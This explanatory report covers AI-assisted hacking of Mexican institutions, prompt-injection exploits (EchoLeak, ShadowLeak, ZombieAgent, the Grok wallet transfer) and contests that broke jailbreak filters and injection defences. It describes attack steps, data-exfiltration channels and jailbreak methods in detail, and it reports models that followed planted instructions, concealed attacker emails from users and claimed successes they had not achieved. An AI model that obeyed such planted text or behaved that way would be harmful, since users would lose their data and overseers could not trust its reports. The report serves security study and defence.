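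They also used OpenAI's models. Gambit reports that ChatGPT advised them on moving through networks and on the risk of detection. They also wrote a program that passed stolen material through an OpenAI model to produce 2,597 reports on 305 servers, and gave these reports to Claude. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Both statements could be true if the models refused the openly criminal requests and answered those that looked ordinary, such as requests to summarise stolen documents.

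An Anthropic representative confirmed that the hacker had kept trying to jailbreak Claude until he succeeded. The company investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also uses examples of such misuse to train Claude. It said a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes "probes" that can disrupt misuse.

The Mexican authorities mostly disputed that there had been a breach. The tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of one, and the electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied that anyone had breached its systems and said that only federal networks were affected.

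The denials are fairly weak evidence, because the hackers had asked Claude to delete logs, and a victim would find more or less clean logs if that had worked. But Gambit sells security services and benefits from attention, and conversations with Claude are an imperfect record of a theft. In the espionage campaign, Claude claimed successes it hadn't had, and it may have exaggerated in Mexico too. Anthropic's confirmation makes the jailbreak hard to doubt, but the amount of data and the list of victims are less certain.

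### Which protections held

Both groups had to get past Claude's refusals, Anthropic's monitoring of accounts and the defences of the organisations they attacked.

| Protection | Espionage campaign | Mexican theft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals | Failed once the hackers posed as security testers | Held for about 40 minutes, then blocked only some requests |
| Account monitoring | Caught the group, but after several break-ins | Apparently failed, since an outside company raised the alarm |
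| Bans | Removed the known accounts over ten days | Removed the accounts, probably after most of the theft |
| Victims' own security | May have stopped most of the attacks on about 30 targets | Reportedly failed at nine or more organisations, but one attempt on a water utility's control systems did not succeed |

The water utility serves Monterrey. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), the hackers compromised its office systems but tried and failed to reach the systems that control its equipment. Keeping them out of those systems was probably the most valuable success in the table, because an attacker who controls a water supply can do more than steal files.

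Monitoring worked better than refusal against the espionage group, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for help with network testing is a criminal, and that each request he sends is one that a criminal is twice as likely to send as an honest tester. One such request raises the chance that the user is a criminal from 0.1% to about 0.2%, which is hardly a reason to refuse. But if the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds double each time:

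odds after *n* requests = (1/999) × 2ⁿ

After ten requests, the chance is about 50%. These numbers are invented, and suspicion would build more slowly in practice because real requests overlap in what they reveal. Still, splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces hides it only from someone who considers each piece separately.

The calculation also shows how monitoring can harm honest testers. A company that banned everyone with a 50% chance of being a criminal would ban one honest tester for every criminal. Waiting for stronger evidence would spare more honest testers but give the criminals more time. A criminal can also spread his requests over several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

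Anthropic announced its improved detection in November 2025, weeks before the Mexican attacks began. The company may have noticed the attacks before Gambit did, but its representative described an investigation of Gambit's claims. The Mexican hackers may have been harder to spot. A thousand prompts over two and a half months is about 13 a day, fewer than many honest programmers send.

A hacker whose account is banned still has his skills and the data he has already taken. Before anyone banned the Mexican hackers, they were already using a second company's models. Others can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where they have no account for a developer to close.

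We know about these two operations because one group sent requests unusually fast and the other left its conversations publicly accessible. More careful hackers might have escaped notice, so these cases probably make monitoring look more effective than it is.

### Similar attacks later in 2026

Hackers continued to use AI in much the same ways. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described intrusions in Mexico between April and June 2026 that hit a transport organisation, federal ministries and water utilities. The attackers ran their own chat interface, which could connect to several language models. An interface like this makes it easy to switch to another company's model after a ban. Unit 42 notes that the attackers left theirs open to the internet, where researchers found it.

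Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University used a version of ChatGPT in 2025 to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Atherton's summer roundup includes an entry dated 1 July 2026 on JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation which a language model reportedly ran. Another entry, dated a week later, concerns someone who reportedly used AI to break into systems on Amazon's cloud service for extortion.

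In September, the president of Spain's data protection agency announced what the agency considers the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent. Muncaster reports in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (2026) that the agent scanned files, logged in and then looked for weaknesses in the application without further direction. It was able to alter personal data and view invoices. The agency had not yet investigated the breach in detail, but it called the agent "an instrument", which suggests that a person was using it. Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse inferred that someone had bypassed an advanced model's safeguards. That is plausible, but the hacker may instead have used a model without effective safeguards.

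The agency's advice was mostly familiar. It included collecting less data, limiting access, fixing vulnerabilities and preparing to respond faster. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and whether or not the model's developer notices the attacker.

### A hostile user and a model without hostile aims

Neither main case suggests that Claude was trying to harm the victims. It refused some requests when the hackers revealed too much about their purpose, and its invented results hindered them. But Anthropic faced intelligent opponents who learned what Claude would refuse and changed their approach. The hackers in the Mexican case replaced a failed cover story with a written plan, then turned to ChatGPT when Claude couldn't provide what they needed. The espionage group designed its framework so that Claude would receive only harmless-looking parts of the attack.

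While writing about the espionage campaign, Murray asked Claude Code for a program he could use for hacking, and it bluntly refused. Like any ordinary test, his request showed only how Claude responds to someone who asks openly.

Giving Claude better goals might not have helped much either. A model that wanted to prevent crime would still have had to decide, from a few lines of text, whether the user had permission to test a network. Honest testers and thieves make many of the same requests, and the conversation often doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. Anthropic could require proof of the network owner's permission before Claude helps with network testing. That would inconvenience honest testers, and some thieves would forge the proof, but they would have to deceive someone who could call the owner and check.

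## Hidden instructions that turn AI assistants against their users

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read. Researchers have repeatedly used it to turn Microsoft and OpenAI products against their users, but confirmed thefts are rare. Of three incidents listed in the AIID under May 2026, one was a successful injection, one was an ordinary failure to check permissions, and one was an attempt that may not have worked.

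Companies' measures against hostile users do little to stop these attacks. Anthropic could ban the hackers who misused Claude, but an attacker who emails malicious instructions to an assistant's owner doesn't need an account with the AI company.

### Why models follow planted instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the text of any email it reads as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing in the model's construction stops the labelled text from influencing what the model does next.

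David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate uses hidden text in his CV to instruct the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the hidden text with the rest and may act on it.

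The programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in September 2022. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Perez and Ribeiro with distinguishing two aims that year, getting the model to do the attacker's task instead of its own and getting it to reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page led a chatbot to override its rules.

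The term recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose a visitor to a school's website types a pupil's name to see that pupil's marks, and the website pastes the text into a database command. An attacker can type a name followed by a second command that deletes all the marks, and the database runs both commands. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never runs the name as a command.

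David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect a similar cure. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, but language models have no equivalent. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker doesn't have. For example, an outsider who can't read an employee's files can send instructions to an assistant that has access to them.

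This difference matters even if training makes models very good at ignoring planted text. If an injection works on only one mailbox in 1,000, a thief can email 10,000 people at almost no cost and still expect to rob ten of them, whereas a defence as reliable as a parameterised query would block every attempt.

SQL injection is also a discouraging precedent. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. David C fears that companies are now doing the same with language models. SQL injection became rare only after years of data leaks, even though programmers had a reliable fix.

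### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could get it to leak this material by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public list of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as follows:

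1. The attacker sends an apparently routine email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the relevant files.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential information.
4. The employee's computer tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the secret in it, to the attacker's server.

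Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The email also included a request that the assistant not mention the email in its answer, so the employee would probably notice a broken image at most.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this sort and had put three safeguards in the way.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
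| A filter to detect injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to a human colleague |
| Removal of outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed links written in a different format |
| A list of approved sites that could supply images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch pages from other sites |

The researchers studied each safeguard until they found a false assumption behind it, then moved on to the next. If each of the three safeguards had independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would have got past them all, but that calculation doesn't apply when attackers tailor their attacks to each safeguard. Yudkowsky's designer has roughly the same problem when he hides more keys on the same disk.

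Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the researchers reported it, and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak was the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to extract data from a working AI product. They also write that the private report and the patch prevented harm. The two statements are consistent only if "weaponized" means that researchers built an attack that worked on the real product. Nobody is known to have had data stolen through it.

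Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products. He blames what he calls the "lethal trifecta", and Copilot had all three parts of it: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a means of sending data out.

### ShadowLeak, a patch and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows how an attacker can get around a patch. In Deep Research mode, ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report, and users can let it read their mailbox as well as the web. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware reported that a single malicious email could lead Deep Research to send personal details from the mailbox to a stranger's server.

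The data left from the victim's own computer in EchoLeak, but from OpenAI's servers in ShadowLeak, where the agent itself opened a web address containing the data. The victim's employer could not see or block that traffic, and the user saw nothing on screen.

The agent blocked the researchers' first attempts, when they asked openly for the data or claimed that the user wanted to share it. The researchers then found out which tools the agent had, read the parts of its reasoning that it displayed, and revised the email several times. Radware reports that the final version worked every time but does not give the number of tests.

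Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI limited ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as provided, so it could no longer add stolen data to the end of one.

On 26 September, Radware reported a way around OpenAI's rule against ChatGPT altering web addresses. In *ZombieAgent*, the malicious email supplies a separate web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opens them in an order that spells out the data. This leaks the same information without altering any address, so ChatGPT never breaks the rule.

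The rule failed because a choice among fixed options can carry a message. With 37 addresses, each choice conveys about 5.2 bits of information (log₂ 37), and even a choice between two conveys one bit. No restriction on how the agent writes addresses can prevent such messages as long as an attacker can influence which ones it opens and see the result.

The researchers got around a second rule. ChatGPT can store facts about a user in memory and use them in later chats. OpenAI had stopped it from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but it could still use memory first and the service afterwards. After a user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT stored instructions to check the attacker's email whenever the user wrote something, so the attack continued in new chats. The researchers also showed that they could alter a stored medical history, which led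 ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December, 81 days after the report, as SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms. Both rules that Radware defeated targeted a route that an attack had taken or might take, rather than the combination Willison describes. Removing that combination would have made Deep Research much less useful, because it is meant to combine a user's own documents with unfamiliar websites.

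### Demonstrations and thefts

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were all demonstrated by researchers who told the developer first. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before the fix, but Radware, which demonstrated ZombieAgent, describes only its own tests and no thefts. Incident counts based on such summaries could mistake researchers' tests for real thefts.

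Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's Gmail and calendar. The extension waits for the user to click before it starts certain built-in tasks, but it did not check that a real person had clicked, so any other extension on the same browser could fake the click. A conventional program without that check would be just as vulnerable, so this flaw is not a prompt injection.

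A demonstration shows that an attack would have worked on the product at the time, but not how many criminals have tried it. Microsoft has reported no thefts, which is mildly reassuring because it runs the servers and can look for signs of an attack. The lack of reports from victims is less reassuring, because in a case like ShadowLeak they would have seen no sign of the attack.

### Three incidents from May 2026

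The clearest real attack involved Bankrbot, which transfers cryptocurrency in response to posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. On 4 May, a user posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok replied publicly with an instruction for Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB tokens to another wallet, and Bankrbot sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at between $155,000 and $200,000.

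Grok may have done nothing unusual, because translating Morse code is a reasonable request, though the original post has disappeared and outsiders can't check its exact wording. Bankrbot made the more serious mistake. It could verify that the order came from Grok's account, but the attacker had written the words, and Bankrbot had no way to check who wanted the transfer.

Accounts differ on how the wallet got the membership token that gave it wider powers to transfer money. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* includes a report that the attacker sent the token to the wallet, whereas CryptoSlate reports only that he noticed it there. If he did send it, a stranger could increase the wallet's powers by sending it a token, which would be a serious flaw even without a chatbot.

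A Bankr developer said an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies in order to prevent this kind of attack, but that the company lost this protection when it rewrote the software. He also said 80% of the money had come back. The remaining 20% would be worth between $31,000 and $40,000, and he planned to discuss it with the token's holders.

In the Instagram takeovers, attackers made their requests to Meta's support bot directly. The attacker started a password reset for somebody else's account, then asked the bot to link a new email address to that account. In some cases the bot sent a verification code to the new address, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. Instructions for tricking the bot began to circulate on Telegram on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama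 White House and a senior member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian messages.

The attackers made their requests openly, so the attack doesn't fit the definition of prompt injection as instructions planted in text. The fault was in the account recovery system, which failed to check that the address receiving the reset link matched the one registered to the account, as ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026) explains. Meta's statement, quoted in GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot*, supports this explanation, since the company promised to "fix the authentication check" before bringing the tool back. That check would have stopped the attackers even if they had persuaded the bot, and an ordinary web form that lacked it would have been vulnerable too.

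Meta disclosed that attackers had taken over 20,225 accounts. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure, which may include accounts that were exposed but not taken over. According to CyberMaterial, the flaw existed from about 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, the day the instructions began to spread. If these dates are right, attackers had about six weeks before Meta noticed.

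Much less is known about the petition to a Brazilian labour court, which the AIID dates to 13 May. According to the entry's title, which Atherton lists, a hidden prompt injection "reportedly tried to manipulate" an AI system called Galileu, which is evidence of an attempt but not of success. As in the CV example, the document's author has an interest in how its reader judges it. A petition normally carries the name of a party or a lawyer, so anyone who hides instructions in one takes a larger risk than an anonymous thief using a mailing list.

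Criminals may be preparing for more ambitious attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. There is little public evidence about these tools, and their development does not show that anyone has used them to steal. One possible explanation for the small number of recorded injections is that other crimes take less skill, but ready-made tools would weaken that explanation. The instructions on Telegram show how little skill a person needs once someone else has worked out the method.

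### Whether developers can solve the problem

Microsoft announced that it had fixed EchoLeak, and OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved. Each fix closed only one route for stealing data, and neither company claimed to have made a model that never follows planted instructions.

David C doubts that anyone will make such a model. He sees "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection the way they mitigated SQL injection, and he advises companies to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. In the same article he goes further and argues that the risk can't be mitigated at all, only reduced. Schneier and Raghavan make a narrower claim, that a general safeguard is impossible with today's models.

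The more limited claim seems better supported, because David C's argument shows only that current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and future ones might be designed differently. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, yet an employee who reads "approve this CV" on a CV will usually not obey it. But people often fall for fraudulent emails, so a model with human judgement would still be a poor safeguard for a bank account. The practical advice for anyone who deploys an assistant today is much the same on either view.

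### Designing for a model that attackers will fool

If a model might follow an attacker's instructions, David C suggests that its designer imagine the worst the attacker could do with direct access to all of the model's tools. The most dependable protection is ordinary program code that limits these tools, because an email that manipulates the model can't change the code's rules.

One remedy is to separate trusted text from untrusted text. The weak version labels outside material, which makes injection harder but still fails if the model follows instructions in the labeled text. A stronger version uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and plans what to do. The second reads outside material, such as an email, but has no tools and can return only a few permitted items, such as a date and an amount. An instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that can act. The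 attacker can still supply a false amount but can't turn a request to read an invoice into a search of the user's mailbox.

Reddy and Gujral argue that a strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Microsoft's patches reportedly included an option to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. But a salesman who wants a summary of his customers' complaints needs an assistant that reads outside emails.

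Another remedy is to limit what the assistant can do. David C recommends a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it processes. An assistant reading a stranger's email should therefore be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do. The principle would have stopped Bankrbot from moving Grok's tokens if Bankr had recognised the words as the attacker's.

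Removing one part of Willison's trifecta is often enough to prevent a leak. For example, a research assistant could browse the web freely until it opened the user's mailbox, after which ordinary code would block all addresses outside an approved list. The block would also have to cover anything the assistant saved to memory, because otherwise the assistant could carry private data into a later session and leak it there. The approved list also needs to be chosen carefully, since the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved Microsoft service.

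Limits can reduce the loss from an attack even when they don't prevent it. CryptoSlate recommends spending caps and lists of approved recipients, enforced outside the model. With a cap of $1,000 a day, an attacker would have needed 200 days to move $200,000 out of Grok's wallet, and somebody would probably have noticed in the first week.

Designers can also require a person to confirm any action that is hard to undo. ShadowLeak worked partly because the agent contacted a strange server without asking the user. Manifold Security considered the flaw in Claude for Chrome more severe for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the extension would then read their mail silently. The confirmation request has to come from ordinary code and show the real recipient and amount, because a model that has been fooled might describe a theft as a routine payment. The request also has to reach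 the right person. Meta's bot asked for a verification code, but sometimes sent the code to the attacker.

Asking users to approve an assistant's actions works badly when it happens too often. Suppose a user approves 50 actions a day and one action in 10,000 is malicious. He will see a malicious action about once every 200 days. By then he will have approved thousands of harmless ones, and he may well approve it without reading it. It is better to ask rarely, about payments and messages to strangers, and to let the assistant read and draft without interruption.

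Monitoring may catch some of the remaining attacks. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, so a series of failed attempts to use a tool may reveal him early. Radware, which sells a product for protecting agents, recommends continuously checking whether an agent's actions still match the user's goals. Both suggestions are weak against an attacker who opens his own account, rehearses there until the email works, and sends it to the victim only once. The victim's employer would then have no failures to detect, though the AI company might.

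None of these measures eliminates the risk, and David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. A court could probably let an assistant summarise petitions if a judge also reads the originals. Letting the assistant decide which petitions to dismiss would be much harder to justify, because the people who write them have a strong incentive to influence it.

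## Contests to break the defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection usually look strong when researchers test them on known attacks and much weaker when attackers can see what fails and try something else. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, a standard planted instruction never worked on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but a program that kept revising its instructions succeeded in 75% of cases. A claim that a defence stops 99% of attacks therefore means little unless we know who chose the attacks and whether they could try again.

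### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic described a pair of filters that add to Claude's own refusals. One filter reads what the user sends, the other reads what Claude writes, and either can block the exchange. Both are language models that Anthropic has trained to recognise dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training as follows:

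1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content they permit and forbid. Recipes for mustard are fine, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A model with no training in refusal writes a large number of requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
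4. The developers train the filters on all of this, along with harmless requests from contractors, so that the filters learn to leave ordinary questions alone.

The output filter estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts Claude off if the estimate gets too high. The input filter also checks for attempts to set up a secret code with Claude, because the output filter doesn't process the question and can classify a coded answer as harmless.

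Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. The participants spent roughly 4,700 hours over two months, and none of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product.

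One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak, since the filters had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the filters, but a criminal could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

The researchers then built a more practical version of the filters and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the filters. The filters raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. They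 also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

A failure rate of 4.4% is low for a hazard and fairly high for an adversary. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made 16 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one forbidden answer:

1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁶ ≈ 0.51

Anthropic chose to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that gets only one answer is not universal. Willison was disappointed by this choice, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. The researchers reply, in effect, that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In their simplified model, the novice has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all of them for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

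This argument is reasonable for novices but much weaker for a trained chemist stuck on one step, and Willison's complaint applies to the chemist.

### The public contest of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break the practical version, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

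Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak. It called another winner's jailbreak borderline, because the attacker had to feed the model parts of an answer. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic decided their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal one. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. On the other hand, real attackers don't have to stop after a week, and nobody passed the contest until at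 least the fifth day.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began with further attacks on the first generation of filters. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for Claude to reassemble. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, which got past an output filter that checked the answer without the question. The researchers therefore replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question.

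This filter used a lot of computing power, so Anthropic put a lighter one in front of it. The final version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger filter. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1% extra computing power.

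The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
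| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | None | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | None | 0.050% |

Two of Anthropic's headline comparisons make the final version look better than this table does. The company says the final version cuts computation 40-fold, but that is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still impressive. The company also says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first generation refused only 0.073% of traffic when retested, which makes the fall about a third.

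The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks. At the first generation's rate, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If they turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none would be:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

Even if the new filters were no better than the old ones, there would be roughly a 12% chance of a result this good. The improvement is probably real, because there is a clear reason why reading both sides of a conversation should help. But a single vulnerability is too few to measure how large the improvement is.

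A footnote in the paper also reports that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Soon afterwards, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, described what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

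*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) followed up by testing this attack on the three Claude models that Anthropic had protected with the filters. The attack got past the latest filter on between 23 and all 25 of the harmful biology prompts (92% to 100%), depending on the model.

Earlier jailbreaks tended to make the model less capable, which limited how much they could help an attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The automated attack reduced the models' capability by less than 5%, so an attacker who uses it may get answers about as good as the model can give.

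The filters still have some value. The paper's conclusion concerns a "well-resourced adversary", and an automated search presumably sends many requests that set off the filters before it finds one that doesn't, so Anthropic could notice the account and ban it. But Anthropic's statement in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system is no longer very reassuring.

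### Twelve defences retested

Anthropic paid people to attack its filters, but many researchers who propose defences test them only on published attacks, or on automatic attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 such defences. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

All the new attacks use the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how the target responds, selects the most promising and updates his approach before the next round. A person can do this by hand. In the automated search that the researchers used against agents, one language model writes the candidates and another scores each from 1 to 10. The first model then revises its candidates using the scores and the target's replies. The search could make up to 800 queries in each case,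 but successful attacks typically took fewer than 100.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had an attack success rate of 2% according to its developers, but the search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, a method of training models against jailbreaks, failed in every case.

The table compares the search with a fixed attack, one standard template for planted instructions. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles things like messages, files and travel bookings.

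| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its own training | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% |
| Spotlighting | Special markers show the model which text to trust | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the outside text | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% |
| PromptGuard | A small filter looks for injected instructions | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% |
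| PIGuard | A similar filter, trained to raise fewer false alarms | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% |
| MELON | The agent runs twice, to see which actions the outside text caused | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% |

The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so anyone who had used only that template would have concluded that the model was safe without any added defence and that every defence was perfect. The search found large differences. Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini but cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini by more than a third. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

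Part of the gap between the columns arises because the search had hundreds of tries and the template had one. But some of the successes depended on understanding the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same suspicious action again, MELON treats the outside text as the cause. When the researchers told the attacking model how this worked, it wrote instructions that applied only in the first run and succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% against the same setup without that knowledge.

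A filter can always block more attacks if it also blocks more harmless input. PIGuard, the filter that held up best with Gemini, cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The researchers also held a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part. They wrote text for an agent to read, watched what it did, and revised the text if the attack failed. Together they beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. Against one version of GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, for example, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded, but the challenge still counted as lost.

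Human attackers and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. Hundreds of people together beat all 29, while a single run of the search beat 69%. Three people each tried all 29. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the results show that a crowd did better than the program, but not that a typical human attacker would.

The attackers also had advantages that a criminal might lack. For instance, the search received the filters' confidence scores, which showed how close an attempt was to getting through. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all.

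The researchers left out one promising family of defences, in which agents decide on their actions before they read any outside text. Agents with a separate planning model are one example. Planted instructions would have failed against these agents in most of the scenarios. The researchers point out that such designs suit only some tasks. But because the study left them out, it is mainly evidence against defences that depend on a model or a filter to recognise an attack.

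### A filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that withstood every attack. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, including a database access code, in the hidden instructions that a developer writes for a model. A second copy of Gemini played a user trying to extract the secrets. In each of up to 500 rounds, it sent ten messages, then kept and revised the five that worked best. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 messages. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells tests of this kind.

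With no defence, Gemini revealed all its secrets almost immediately. In the longer tests, a pair of filters on the user's messages lasted 39 rounds against the attacker, and a rule telling the model never to reveal its secrets lasted 49. Marking the user's text as data only lasted 84 rounds, telling the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's lasted 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted 277.

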